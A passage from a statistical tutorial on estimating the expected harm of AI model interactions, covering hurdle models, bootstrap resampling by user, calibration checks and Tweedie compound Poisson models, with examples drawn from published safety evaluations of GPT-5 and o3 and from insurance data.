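Neither trend is well established. Trout and colleagues say the data behind the indices are too noisy and cover too short a period to support strong conclusions. More incidents would also tend to produce larger record losses, even if the distribution of severity stayed the same. With four times as many incidents, the typical largest loss would be twice as large if α were 2, four times if α were 1 and more than eight times if α were 0.65. To show that severity itself has risen, researchers would have to compare whole distributions of losses, and nobody has collected data on enough losses to do so.

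### Unsafe answers from o3 and GPT-5

Researchers who can generate the outputs themselves can measure both incidence and severity with much more data. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI did this to compare two kinds of safety training in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). Older models learned to comply with a request or refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. In safe-completion training, the reward is the helpfulness of the answer multiplied by a safety score that falls with the severity of any violation, so the model learns to help as far as it safely can.

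They tested the models on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic about sensitive subjects and drew four answers to each. A grading model marked every answer safe or unsafe. Using a separate grading prompt, it also rated the harmfulness of answers as negligible, low, moderate or high. The table compares GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training, with o3, which had the old.

| User's intent | Share of answers that were unsafe | Harmfulness of the unsafe answers |
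|---|---|---|
| Benign | Lower with GPT-5 | Shifted from moderate to low or negligible |
| Unclear (dual-use) | 9 percentage points lower | Shifted from moderate to low or negligible |
| Malicious | 10 percentage points lower | Fewer high, more low |

GPT-5 and o3 differ in much more than safety training, so Yuan and colleagues also trained two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. The new training reduced the rate of unsafe answers when intent was unclear but hardly changed it for benign or malicious prompts. Unsafe answers became less harmful for all three types of prompt. For malicious prompts, the benefit was therefore almost entirely in severity, and comparing only the rates of unsafe answers would have missed it.

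The largest published difference in severity comes from a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological threats. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers, 14.7% were at least moderately harmful (11.0% moderately and 3.7% highly), compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers, so the share of all its answers that were at least moderately harmful must have been at least 65% lower than o3's.

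Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policies, also found GPT-5's answers safer than o3's. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's, and gave GPT-5 the worst rating half as often.

These figures do not directly measure the incidence and severity of harm from ChatGPT. The prompts all concern sensitive subjects, so the share of unsafe answers is much higher than it would be in ordinary traffic. The harmfulness scale also combines how bad the harm could be with how likely it is. An answer that could cause moderate harm is rated "low" if the harm is unlikely and "moderate" if its likelihood is more than trivial.

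These levels already include that likelihood, so an analyst can multiply them by the share of unsafe answers to estimate expected harm. Multiplying by a rate of actual harm instead, or by an extra factor for the chance that users act on an answer, would count the likelihood twice, as in the earlier example of advice about medication.

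## Multiplying the two estimates and checking the result

An analyst estimates the expected harm of an interaction by multiplying the incidence model's prediction by the severity model's, π(x) × m(x). A hurdle model gives the same result whether software fits its two parts together or one at a time.

The reason lies in the likelihood, the quantity that the fitting procedure maximises. A harmless interaction contributes 1 − π(x) to it. A harmful interaction with score y contributes π(x) × g(y | x), where g is the probability density that the severity model assigns to that score. Let z be 1 for a harmful interaction and 0 for a harmless one. The logarithm of the likelihood is then

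ℓ = Σ [zᵢ log π(xᵢ) + (1 − zᵢ) log(1 − π(xᵢ))] + Σ log g(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The first sum covers all interactions and depends only on the incidence coefficients, while the second covers only the harmful ones and depends only on the severity coefficients. Maximising each sum separately therefore maximises the total. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban, 2026) credits this result to Mullahy's 1986 paper on hurdle models.

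Incidence and severity can be estimated separately only if the two models have no coefficient in common. The two parts of a Tobit model can't be, because the same coefficients determine whether harm occurs and how large it is. Nor can those of Lambert's zero-inflated model, because the Poisson mean λ affects both the probability of a zero and the size of the counts.

### The precision of the product

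Fitting the two parts separately does not by itself make the estimate more precise. Without covariates, the product is the sample mean, as in the first section, so it has the same standard error. If topic is the only covariate in both parts, the same is true within each topic.

The size of that standard error depends on how many harmful interactions there are and how much their severity varies. Let n be the number of interactions and CV the coefficient of variation of severity, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. The mean of Y² is πm²(1 + CV²), and subtracting (πm)² gives the variance of Y. Dividing this variance by n and by (πm)² gives the square of the relative standard error:

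(1 − π)/(nπ) + CV²/(nπ)

The term on the left comes from incidence and the term on the right from severity. When harm is rare, 1 − π is almost 1, and nπ is about k, the number of harmful interactions. The relative standard error is therefore about

√((1 + CV²)/k)

| CV of severity | Relative standard error with 590 harmful cases | Share of variance due to severity | Harmful cases needed for a 10% error |
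|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1% | 0% | 100 |
| 1 | 5.8% | 50% | 200 |
| 3 | 13.0% | 90% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 41.4% | 99% | 10,100 |

With a CV of 3, the error is 13%, compared with 4% for incidence alone. Knowing the incidence exactly would only lower it to 12.4%. The formula requires severity to have a finite variance. If severity has a Pareto tail with an index of 2 or less, the CV of the logged severities tends to keep rising as data accumulate, and the formula underestimates the error.

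When severity comes in levels, the CV depends on the weights. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) reports severity levels for 1,250 responses from language models, of which 95 were low, 39 medium, 7 high and the rest zero. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the mean score is 0.155 and its relative standard error is 9%. With weights of 1, 10 and 100, the mean is 0.948 and the error is 23%, because the seven high-severity responses now account for 59% of the total. (Over 60% of the prompts were themselves harmful, so neither mean describes ordinary traffic.)

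### Where separate models help

Having two models is useful because an analyst can treat them differently, most simply by giving each its own covariates. Roy and colleagues allowed different covariates for whether a tooth was diseased and for how badly, and the reason to do so is stronger with a harm log because it has so few harmful cases. Severity can also be harder to predict. Acemoglu and colleagues fitted a hurdle model to the number of car insurance claims drivers made in five years. Among drivers with at least one claim, 13 covariates explained only 3.4% of the uncertainty in the number of claims, on a scale like the R² of linear regression.

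When the incidence and severity models rely on different covariates, their predictions can seem to conflict. *A Latent-Space Statistical Learning Framework for Semicontinuous Outcomes* (2026) warns that models based on decision trees may place a case in the lowest-risk tenth for occurrence but predict extreme severity for it. Both predictions can be right. For example, questions about drug doses may rarely get a bad answer, but a bad answer can cause serious harm. The severity prediction is less trustworthy if it is based on only a handful of harmful cases.

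The incidence and severity estimates can also use different samples. If the incidence sample contains k₁ harmful cases and reviewers score the severity of k₂, the relative standard error becomes √(1/k₁ + CV²/k₂). For example, if a panel of doctors has time to score only 200 of the 590 harmful interactions, chosen at random, and the CV is 1, the error rises from 5.8% to 8.2%. That increase may be acceptable if the doctors' scores are better.

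The largest gain comes from pooling. Suppose that 2,000 of the personal-advice interactions are about medication and that ten of them did harm. With a CV of 3, an estimate from these interactions alone has a relative standard error of 100%. If the analyst keeps the separate incidence for medication but uses the mean severity of all 500 personal-advice cases, the error falls to 34%. This assumes that harm from medication advice is about as severe as other harm from personal advice. If it is twice as severe, the estimate will be half of what it should be, and the standard error won't reflect this bias.

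### Resampling by user

These formulas treat harmful interactions as independent, but one user can account for many of them. Suppose the CV is 3 and the 590 cases came from 118 users with five each. If each user's five cases are equally severe, the log contains only 118 independent observations, and the relative standard error is 29% instead of 13%. If severity varies as much within users as between them, the standard error is 15%.

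Real logs contain far fewer users than conversations. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. These included 15,555 conversations about health from 754 people. An AI judge rated the safety of the answers from 1 to 7, and each conversation received the score of its least safe answer. Depending on the country, 21% to 26% of conversations scored 3 or below, which the researchers call high-risk, and 52% to 62% of users had at least one such conversation. Because conversations cluster by user, the researchers treat their p-values as indicative only.

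An analyst can allow for clustering by resampling users, a version of the method known as the bootstrap:

1. Draw users at random, with replacement, until the sample has as many users as the log. Some users will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Include every interaction of each user drawn, harmless ones too.
3. Fit both models to this sample and multiply their predictions.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more. The middle 95% of the products is the confidence interval.

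Both models should use the same resample each time, because a user with many harmful interactions may also have unusually severe ones. Drawing separate resamples for the two models would lose that connection and usually make the interval too narrow.

The bootstrap can't produce a severity higher than the highest in the log, so it understates the uncertainty when the tail is heavy. It does show when the estimate depends on one user. If one user accounts for half of all harm, the estimate will fall by about half in the roughly 37% of resamples that omit that user.

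### Both parts must describe the same interactions

The product is correct only if the severity sample represents the interactions counted in the incidence estimate. This condition is easy to violate when correcting a classifier's mistakes.

In the earlier example, a classifier flagged 531 harmful interactions and 999 harmless ones. Suppose reviewers read every flagged interaction and score the harmless ones zero. The mean score is 8.78 over the confirmed harms but 3.05 over all flagged interactions. The analyst also has two incidence estimates, the flagged rate of 0.153% and the corrected rate of 0.059%.

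| Incidence | Mean severity | Product | Compared with the true 0.00518 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected, 0.059% | Confirmed harms, 8.78 | 0.00518 | Correct |
| Corrected, 0.059% | All flags, 3.05 | 0.00180 | 2.9 times too low |
| Flagged, 0.153% | Confirmed harms, 8.78 | 0.01344 | 2.6 times too high |
| Flagged, 0.153% | All flags, 3.05 | 0.00466 | 10% too low |

Correcting the incidence estimate but leaving the zeros in the severity sample adjusts for false positives twice and understates harm almost threefold. Making neither correction causes a much smaller error. The flagged rate is too high and the mean severity over all flags is too low, but these two errors cancel, so the estimate misses only the 10% of harm that the classifier failed to flag.

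The two estimates also have to use the same cut-off for harm. Model A in the section on scales had 1,600 mild, 400 moderate and 80 severe cases in 100,000 conversations. With weights of 1, 10 and 100, its expected harm is 0.136. If experts review only the moderate and severe cases, they will report a mean severity of 25. Multiplying this by the incidence of all harm, 2.08%, gives 0.52, almost four times the correct value. To get the correct value, the analyst multiplies 25 by the incidence of moderate and severe harm, 0.48%, and adds the expected harm from mild cases separately.

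Reviewers must also have had the same information in both samples. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had the judge rescore 1,834 of the Indian conversations with access to what each user had revealed about their health in earlier conversations. The share rated high-risk rose from 29.3% to 44.4%. The newly flagged conversations may be more or less serious than the others, so an analyst who uses the higher rate needs a mean severity from the same round of scoring.

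Severities from outside the log are the hardest to match to the incidents being counted. Trout and colleagues calculate the expected loss from AI incidents as severity × probability × usage, and suggest extrapolating severity from the cost of similar incidents that did not involve AI, such as data breaches. They expect the probabilities to come eventually from insurance tables and simulated deployments. But breaches with a known cost are mostly ones that someone thought worth reporting or claiming for, while a simulation may count every leaked email address. In that case, multiplying the average cost of the known breaches by the frequency of simulated leaks would greatly overstate the loss.

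### A hurdle model of AI search answers

Economists have fitted a hurdle model to logs of real AI use, although not to measure harm to users. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied whether AI search tools credit the web pages they read. Their data come from LMArena, a site where users compare two models' answers to the same question. They analysed 13,929 answers from March and April 2025, from 11 models made by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The full dataset has 3,642 users.

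The outcome is the attribution gap, the number of relevant pages in a model's search log minus the number it cites. The gap was zero for 39% of answers. A logistic regression predicts whether there is a gap from the model's family, the topic and the logarithm of the answer's length. A negative binomial distribution with the zeros cut off (a distribution for counts that vary more than a Poisson distribution allows) describes the size of the gap. Its equation is

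log λ = family + topic + length + pages found + (family × topic) + (family × pages found)

where each term stands for a covariate and its coefficient. The products in brackets allow the effects of topic and of pages found to differ between families. Because λ is the mean before removing the zeros, the mean size of a gap is λ/(1 − f(0)), where f(0) is the probability that the full distribution gives to zero.

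Strauss and colleagues then multiplied the predicted probability of a gap by its predicted size for a standard question about current affairs, with five pages found and an answer of 2,089 characters. In the table, the size of the gap is the expected gap divided by the probability of a gap.

| Model family | Probability of a gap | Mean size of a gap | Expected gap | 95% interval for the expected gap |
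|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.5% | 1.7 | 0.18 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Gemini | 70.3% | 4.3 | 3.04 | 2.80 to 3.28 |
| Sonar (Perplexity) | 99.3% | 3.1 | 3.12 | 2.99 to 3.25 |

Gemini and Sonar leave about the same number of pages uncited on average. Sonar almost always leaves a few uncited, while Gemini does so less often but leaves more uncited when it does. A regression on the average alone would not have shown this difference.

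It would also have hidden most of the effect of answer length. In the model without the products, doubling an answer's length raises the odds of a gap by about 12% but reduces λ by about 11%.

The weak point is that a recorded gap of zero may not be real. GPT-4o's logs seem to list only the pages it goes on to cite, so Strauss and colleagues attribute its small gap to incomplete disclosure rather than better crediting. Gemini's logs show no page visits for 34% of answers, which also count as gaps of zero. A hurdle model treats all these zeros as real. A zero-inflated model fitted better once the equation included the products, but the researchers kept the hurdle model because it was easier to interpret.

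The confidence intervals are probably too narrow. They come from a parametric bootstrap, which simulates from the fitted model instead of resampling users. That model treats the answers as independent, even though users asked several questions and each question has two answers.

The study shows that the method works on AI logs, but missing attribution is at most a harm to publishers, and the number of uncited pages does not measure how serious that harm is. No one appears to have published a hurdle or Tweedie model fitted to a log of harm scores. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) applies insurance models of frequency and severity to AI usage, but the losses it models are a company's costs of serving its users.

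Xu and colleagues come closer in their work on insuring AI agents. For each run of an agent, they estimate the expected loss to an insurer as

L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

where p is the probability of a claim, v the share of the loss attributable to the agent and ρ the share that the customer bears. S is the size of the loss, D the deductible and C the insurer's limit. This is incidence times severity with the terms of a contract added. However, rules written by the researchers supply the severities, and p and S both depend on the same risk score for the agent's actions. The calculation therefore can't show how incidence and severity behave in real losses.

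Roy Chowdhury and Garimella have released their safety labels for each conversation, along with users' age and gender, and these data may be enough to fit a two-part model. They report average scores and the share of high-risk conversations, but the model could show separately which users receive unsafe answers more often and which users' unsafe answers are worse. It would estimate judged risk, not actual harm, because the scores already include the likelihood of harm.

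### Comparing two versions of a model

Developers often want to know whether a new version of a model does more harm than the old one. Souto, Wang and Shuryak (2026), in *Bayesian Causal Forests for Zero-Inflated Continuous Outcomes*, write the effect of a treatment on this kind of outcome as a difference between two products. With 1 for the new version and 0 for the old, it is

effect = π₁m₁ − π₀m₀

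Some algebra separates the contributions of the two parts:

effect = (π₁ − π₀) × (m₀ + m₁)/2 + (m₁ − m₀) × (π₀ + π₁)/2

Suppose the old version has an incidence of 0.059% and a mean severity of 8.78, as in the invented log, and the new version has an incidence of 0.050% and a mean severity of 12. Expected harm rises by 0.00082, from 0.00518 to 0.006. The lower incidence reduces it by 0.00094, and the higher severity increases it by 0.00176. A developer who tracked only the number of harmful interactions would have reported a 15% improvement.

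That increase could be due to chance. With a million interactions for each version and a CV of 3, the 95% interval for the effect runs from −0.0013 to 0.0029. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this size, the developer would need about 7,300 harmful cases, or roughly 13 million interactions, from each version.

Souto and colleagues apply the idea to a trial of panitumumab, a cancer drug, with 520 patients. The outcome was the number of days with severe side effects, and 24% of patients had none. Adding the drug to chemotherapy increased the average by about 10 days per patient (95% interval 3.6 to 16.6). The probability of having any such days rose by only 3 percentage points (interval −4 to 10), so most of the increase came from patients with severe side effects having them for more days.

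Much of the effect came from longer treatment. Patients on panitumumab were treated for 130 days on average, and the others for 84. When the researchers counted side effects from only the first 84 days, the raw difference between the groups fell from 12.1 days to 3.1. The same problem arises if a new AI model holds longer conversations. It could do more harm per conversation but no more per message, so the developer should report both rates.

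Randomly assigning users to versions makes the comparison of expected harm fair, but not the comparison of severity, because the two versions may do harm in different interactions. In the earlier example, preventing the mild technical harms raised mean severity. Souto and colleagues describe this as selection bias. Their method for reducing it still assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both whether harm occurs and how large it is.

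Giving both versions the same prompts lets evaluators compare severity on prompts where both did harm. It also cancels differences in what users ask. Strauss and colleagues used paired answers on LMArena to cancel these differences. For each model, they regressed the difference in citations between the two answers on the difference in pages visited. Each extra page added between 0.19 and 0.45 citations, and this figure varied more between models from the same company than between companies.

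Comparisons without random assignment or matched prompts are much weaker. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the share of high-risk health conversations rose steadily in all four countries from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o and GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. The pattern held after adjusting for the type of question and among people who had used consecutive models. But the researchers can't fully separate the effect of the model from the effect of the period when people used it. Conversation length could also explain part of the rise, because a conversation with more answers has more chances to include an unsafe one.

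Estimating which groups of users a change affects requires even more data. Souto and colleagues compared several methods for doing this in simulations with 500 observations. When 85% of the outcomes were zero, leaving about 75 positive values, a gamma hurdle model did worse than a model that ignored the zeros, even though the positive values followed a gamma distribution. Their own method, which uses ensembles of decision trees for both parts, did better. But it applies the same smearing correction to both versions, so it would miss an increase in mean severity that came only from a wider spread of scores.

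### Checking predictions on new data

Before relying on the product, an analyst should test it on interactions not used to fit the models. The most useful test is calibration, which compares predicted and observed values within groups. For incidence, the analyst compares the number of harmful interactions, and for severity, their mean score. The table gives an invented result for a later log with the same number of interactions on each topic.

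| Topic | Harmful interactions, predicted and observed | Mean severity, predicted and observed | Total harm, predicted and observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 90, 95 | 2.0, 2.1 | 180, 200 |
| Personal advice | 500, 510 | 10, 14 | 5,000, 7,140 |

Total harm is 42% higher than predicted, almost entirely because personal-advice cases were more severe than predicted. Whether the severity model needs changing depends on how widely the severity scores vary within that topic. The rise in mean severity from 10 to 14 is more than five standard errors if the coefficient of variation is 1, but only 1.8 standard errors if it is 3, in which case the rise could be due to chance.

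The product needs a check of its own, because two well-calibrated models can give a badly calibrated product. Suppose the analyst includes topic in the severity model but leaves it out of the incidence model. The incidence model predicts 0.059% for every interaction, which gives the right total of 590, and the severity model correctly predicts 2 and 10. The average product, however, is

0.00059 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10) = 0.00165

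This is less than a third of the true 0.00518. Harm is most common in the topic where it is also most severe, but the incidence model has spread the harmful cases evenly over the two topics. A covariate that strongly affects both incidence and severity should therefore be in both models.

*A Theoretical Framework Bridging Model Validation and Loss Ratio in Insurance* (Hedges, 2025) assumes that each prediction equals the true value multiplied by a random error. If the errors of the two models are unrelated, their variances add on a logarithmic scale. For example, if the standard deviation on that scale is 0.2 for incidence and 0.5 for severity, it is √(0.04 + 0.25), or 0.54, for the product. Halving the error in incidence only reduces this to 0.51, while halving the error in severity reduces it to 0.32, so it is better to improve the less accurate model first. This calculation doesn't hold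 if both models omit the same important covariate, because their errors are then related.

If an analyst assigns interactions to the fitting and test sets at random, the same user will often appear in both, and a flexible model can score well by learning patterns specific to those users. Keeping all of a user's interactions in one set prevents this. Fitting on older interactions and testing on newer ones gives a better guide to future harm, because it shows how accurate the estimate remains as the deployed model and its users change.

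Severe cases are so rare that their number in a random test set varies a lot. Guo, Dong and Quan (2026), in *Starting Off on the Wrong Foot*, simulated insurance losses and put 30% of each dataset in a test set. With random splits, the number of extreme losses in the test set averaged 90, with a standard deviation of 7.7. A method that chooses a test set resembling the whole dataset reduced the standard deviation to 1.3. In the invented log, a random 30% test set would contain 9 of the 30 highest scores on average, but anything from 4 to 14 would be unsurprising. Balancing the sets helps compare two models fairly, but it doesn't make future harm less variable, so the stability of balanced tests is not a measure of uncertainty about that harm.

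Finally, the measure of error should be lowest, on average, when the prediction equals the true expected harm. Mean absolute error, the average distance between prediction and outcome, is instead minimised by predicting the median, which is zero whenever fewer than half of interactions do harm. In the invented log, predicting zero for every interaction gives a mean absolute error of 0.0052, while predicting the true expected harm for each topic gives 0.0103.

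Squared error does favour the mean, but only slightly. In the same log, the true topic means reduce it by just 0.5% compared with predicting zero, and a single extreme case could swamp that difference. Because the likelihood splits, an analyst can instead score each part by its own log-likelihood on the test data and then check the calibration of the product. (Tweedie deviance scores the product directly.)

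Xu and colleagues could use mean absolute error to evaluate their insurance prices because they compared each price with an expected loss calculated from their rules. If an insurer used mean absolute error to compare prices with actual claims, most of which would be zero, a price of zero would have the lowest error.

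## A single Tweedie model for both parts

A Tweedie model replaces the separate equations for incidence and severity with one equation for expected harm. It treats total harm as the sum of a random number of harmful events, each with a random size. The model is convenient, but it assumes a fixed relationship between frequency and severity that will not hold in many harm logs.

### A Poisson number of gamma losses

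Yang, Qian and Zou (2016), in *Insurance Premium Prediction via Gradient Tree-Boosted Tweedie Compound Poisson Models*, build the distribution in steps. Applied to a log of each user's total harm in a month, the steps are:

1. The number of harmful events, N, follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ. This mean is the frequency.
2. Each event has a size from a gamma distribution with mean τ and shape α. The sizes do not depend on each other or on N.
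3. The month's harm, Y, is the sum of the N sizes, or exactly zero if N is zero.

The CV of event sizes is 1/√α, so a small α means widely varying sizes. The probability of a harmless month, the mean and the variance follow directly:

P(Y = 0) = e^(−λ)

μ = λτ

variance = λτ²/α + λτ²

The first term of the variance comes from differences in the size of events and the second from differences in their number.

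Suppose λ = 0.5, τ = 4 and α = 1. About 60.7% of users have no harm in a given month, mean harm is 2 and the variance is 16. Incidence is 39.3%, which is lower than the frequency of 0.5 because some users have several events in a month. For the same reason, harmed users average a total of 5.08, although the average event scores 4.

The Tweedie form describes the same distribution with the mean μ, the variance power p and the dispersion φ, defined so that

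variance = φμ^p

Smyth and Jørgensen (2001), in *Fitting Tweedie’s Compound Poisson Model to Insurance Claims Data*, give the conversions:

p = (α + 2)/(α + 1)

φ = λ^(1−p) τ^(2−p) / (2 − p)

Solving for frequency and mean event size gives

λ = μ^(2−p) / [φ(2 − p)]

τ = φ(2 − p) μ^(p−1)

In the example, p is 1.5 and φ is 5.66, and substituting these values into the last two formulas gives back 0.5 and 4. Because α is positive, p lies between 1 and 2. It approaches 1 when events are about the same size and 2 when their sizes vary enormously.

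A Tweedie GLM usually uses a log link for μ, while φ and p are the same for every user. If users are active for different lengths of time, the analyst divides each user's total by w, the number of months observed. The variance is then φμ^p/w, and the probability of no harm is e^(−λw).

### The deviance

Software fits the equation for μ by minimising the total deviance, which for a single outcome y is

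d(y, μ) = 2 × [yμ^(1−p)/(p − 1) + μ^(2−p)/(2 − p) − y^(2−p)/((p − 1)(2 − p))]

The deviance is zero when the prediction equals the outcome. For a harmless interaction, it reduces to 2μ^(2−p)/(2 − p), a modest penalty that grows with the predicted harm μ. If the prediction approaches zero for an interaction that did harm, the deviance goes to infinity. Predicting no harm for every interaction, which does well on mean absolute error, therefore gets the worst possible score.

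Deviance also separates good predictions from poor ones more clearly than squared error. If every harmful score in the invented log equals the mean harmful score for its topic and p is 1.5, predicting the two topic means instead of the overall mean cuts average deviance from 0.562 to 0.267, but cuts average squared error by only 0.4%. An analyst can score a two-part model the same way, with π(x) × m(x) as the prediction.

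The predicted means are fairly robust. According to Smyth and Jørgensen, they depend more on the assumed mean and variance than on the exact Poisson and gamma shapes, and they remain consistent even if φ varies between groups. That is, the estimates approach the true values as data accumulate, provided the equation for the mean is right.

### Choosing the variance power

The simplest option is to fix p at 1.5. *A Latent-Space Statistical Learning Framework for Semicontinuous Outcomes* notes that this often gives stable predictions of average losses for standard insurance portfolios.

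Analysts commonly estimate p with a profile likelihood, fitting the model at each of several candidate values and keeping the value that makes the data most probable. *Dispersion Modeling in Zero-inflated Tweedie Models* (Gu, 2024) describes this method for an extended version of the model. Analysts cannot pick the p with the lowest deviance, because changing p changes the scale of the deviance. A total of 10 could come from any positive number of events, so the likelihood includes an infinite sum, which makes it slow to compute.

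If the log records individual events, the analyst can take the shortcut of estimating α from the event sizes and converting it to p. In *Making Tweedie’s compound Poisson model more accessible*, Delong, Lindholm and Wüthrich (2021) estimated α as 1.56 from 2,795 simulated insurance claims, which gives a p of 1.39. The true α was 1.5, which gives a p of 1.40.

### Which logs suit the model

The Tweedie model suits totals over a period, such as harm per user per month, where one total can include several events. It is especially useful when the log contains the totals but not the number of events. For example, a company might know how much it refunded each customer in a month for an agent's mistakes, but not how many mistakes the agent made.

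Smyth and Jørgensen tested how much the missing counts matter, using Swedish motor insurance data from 1977 that cover 5,406 claims in 280 categories of driver and car. They estimated p at 1.725 with the counts and 1.775 without them. The estimated cost for the most expensive make of car was 1.56 times that for the baseline make with the counts, and 1.66 times without them. These differences are small, but only 20 of the 280 categories had no claims. Harm totals for individual users would include far more zeros, so the missing counts could matter more.

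If each interaction gets at most one harm score, the Tweedie model adds little. The count can only be zero or one, so it contains the same information as incidence. The Poisson assumption causes no problem at an incidence of 0.5%, since it puts the probability of two or more events in an interaction at about 1 in 80,000. At an incidence of 40%, it would imply that 23% of harmful interactions contained several events, which is impossible in such a log. A hurdle model with a logistic first part and a gamma second part describes the log directly and avoids the Tweedie model's main restriction.

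### Frequency and severity must move together

With φ and p fixed, the conversion formulas make frequency proportional to μ^(2−p) and mean event size proportional to μ^(p−1). Both exponents are positive when p is between 1 and 2, so a covariate that raises or lowers expected harm must move frequency and severity in that same direction.

The two topics in the invented log happen to satisfy this. Expected harm is 250 times as high for personal advice as for technical questions, and frequency is 50 times as high, so p has to solve

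250^(2−p) = 50

The solution, p = 1.29, also gives the correct severity ratio, because 250^0.29 is 5. With φ = 33.8, the model reproduces the incidence and mean severity of both topics.

Even this fit depends on a coincidence, because p also determines how much event sizes vary. A p of 1.29 is correct only if severity within each topic has a CV of 0.64. If the CV is different, the model divides the same 250-fold difference differently between incidence and severity.

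| CV of event sizes | p | Frequency ratio | Severity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 1.29 | 50 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 144 |

If severity has a coefficient of variation of 3, a Tweedie model with p set to match that spread would attribute almost all of the difference between the topics to severity, although most of it comes from incidence.

Insurance data often break the restriction. In the Swedish data, the number of years since a driver's last claim affected claim frequency and claim size in opposite directions. Boucher and Coulibaly (2023), in *Bonus-Malus Scale Premiums for Tweedie's Compound Poisson Models*, studied collision insurance in Ontario. Drivers with at least two claims in the previous six years later claimed 57% more often than average, but their claims were 1% cheaper than average.

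A comparison of model versions can fail in the same way. In the earlier example, the new version had 15% fewer harmful interactions but 16% more expected harm, because mean severity rose. With p = 1.5, a Tweedie model would split that increase into an 8% rise in frequency and an 8% rise in severity, so a developer who relied on it would think that harm had become more common.

### A third topic that breaks the fit

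Suppose the log also has a third topic, medication, with 100,000 questions. Only two of them led to harm, but the mean severity was 1,000, so expected harm is 0.02 per question, between the figures for the other two topics. A Tweedie model with a separate mean for each topic estimates all three means correctly. But with p = 1.29 and φ = 33.8, it gives the wrong incidence and severity for medication.

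| Topic | Expected harm | Incidence in the log | Incidence in the model | Mean severity in the log | Mean severity in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 0.0002 | 0.010% | 0.010% | 2 | 2 |
| Personal advice | 0.05 | 0.500% | 0.500% | 10 | 10 |
| Medication | 0.02 | 0.002% | 0.261% | 1,000 | 7.7 |

The model implies 261 mild harms, whereas the log contains two very serious ones. A developer might respond to many mild harms by improving ordinary answers, but to two very serious ones by investigating each incident in detail.

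No other value of p solves the problem. Expected harm is 100 times as high for medication questions as for technical questions, but harm occurs a fifth as often. Matching both ratios requires 100^(2−p) = 1/5, or p = 2.35. Expected harm is 2.5 times as high for personal advice as for medication questions, and harm occurs 250 times as often, which requires p = −4.03. Both values are outside the range from 1 to 2, in which the Tweedie distribution is a sum of gamma losses.

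The error also makes the mean look more precise than it is. The model's variance for medication implies a standard error of 7% of the mean, as if the estimate rested on about 261 events. It rests on two, so the standard error is at least 71%. The estimate of 0.02 is correct for the log but is weak evidence about future traffic, and the model's confidence interval would be too narrow to show this.

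Re-estimating φ from all three topics reduces the error in implied incidence for medication but introduces one for the other two topics. The usual estimate of φ is the average of (y − μ)²/μ^p. With p still at 1.29, this estimate rises from 33.8 to about 430 if medication harms vary as much, relative to their mean, as harms in the other topics. Implied incidence for medication then falls to 0.02%, which is still ten times too high, and implied incidence for the other two topics becomes about 13 times too low.

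A few extreme losses have the same effect within a single group. *A Latent-Space Statistical Learning Framework for Semicontinuous Outcomes* fits Tweedie distributions to insurance losses, 39.7% of which are zero. Large losses pushed up φ, which lowered the implied frequency. The fitted distribution therefore had too many zeros, with 48.3% when p and φ were estimated together and 43.6% when φ was adjusted afterwards. In a harm log, this mistake would be hard to see in the share of zeros. If φ were ten times too high, the model would estimate an incidence of 0.059% as 0.0059%, but the share of zeros would only rise from 99.941% to 99.994%. The calibration check on the number of harmful cases would reveal the error.

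### Giving dispersion its own covariates

Smyth and Jørgensen's remedy is to let φ vary as well as μ, with an equation for each:

log μ(x) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_K x_K

log φ(x) = c₀ + c₁x₁ + … + c_K x_K

A double generalized linear model lets both the mean and the dispersion φ vary by topic. In the three-topic log, φ stays at 33.8 for technical questions and personal advice and rises to about 4,400 for medication. The conversion formulas then give the correct incidence of 0.002% and mean severity of 1,000 for medication.

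The second equation, for dispersion, mattered a great deal in the Swedish data. Smyth and Jørgensen measured each covariate's importance by how much twice the log-likelihood fell when they removed it. Removing the number of years since the last claim lowered it by 1,191 in the dispersion equation and by 364 in the equation for the mean. Letting dispersion vary had a much smaller effect on estimated costs. The estimated cost for the most expensive make of car was 1.39 times the baseline with constant dispersion and 1.56 times with varying dispersion.

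When only totals are available, the standard fitting method alternates between two regressions. The first estimates μ, giving less weight to observations with high dispersion. The second estimates φ using the resulting deviances as outcomes, which assumes that the average deviance is close to φ. This assumption fails when events are rare. Smyth and Jørgensen's formulas imply that the approximation is poor when 2λ/(p − 1) is below 1. For technical questions, this quantity is 0.0007, and the average deviance is about 0.02 although φ is 33.8. If the log records the number of events, the analyst can avoid this problem by fitting the counts and totals jointly.

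With event counts, a log link in every equation and a constant shape, the double model is closely related to a pair of separate models. Delong and colleagues prove that a Poisson model for frequency and a gamma model for severity translate into it as follows:

log μ = log λ + log τ

log φ = −log(2 − p) − (p − 1) log λ + (2 − p) log τ

If the same covariates appear in all the equations, the two approaches give the same fitted model, and the estimated means do not depend on p. The formulas also show that constant dispersion is justified only if each covariate's effect on log λ, multiplied by p − 1, equals its effect on log τ, multiplied by 2 − p.

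The repaired Tweedie model again has two equations, one for μ and one for φ, and it can need more coefficients than separate models do. Suppose frequency depends on ten covariates and severity on three of those ten. Separate models need 15 coefficients, including intercepts. The Tweedie model needs 22, because all ten covariates generally affect both μ and φ. The extra coefficients are a real drawback when the log has a few hundred harmful cases.

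### Extra zeros and boosted trees

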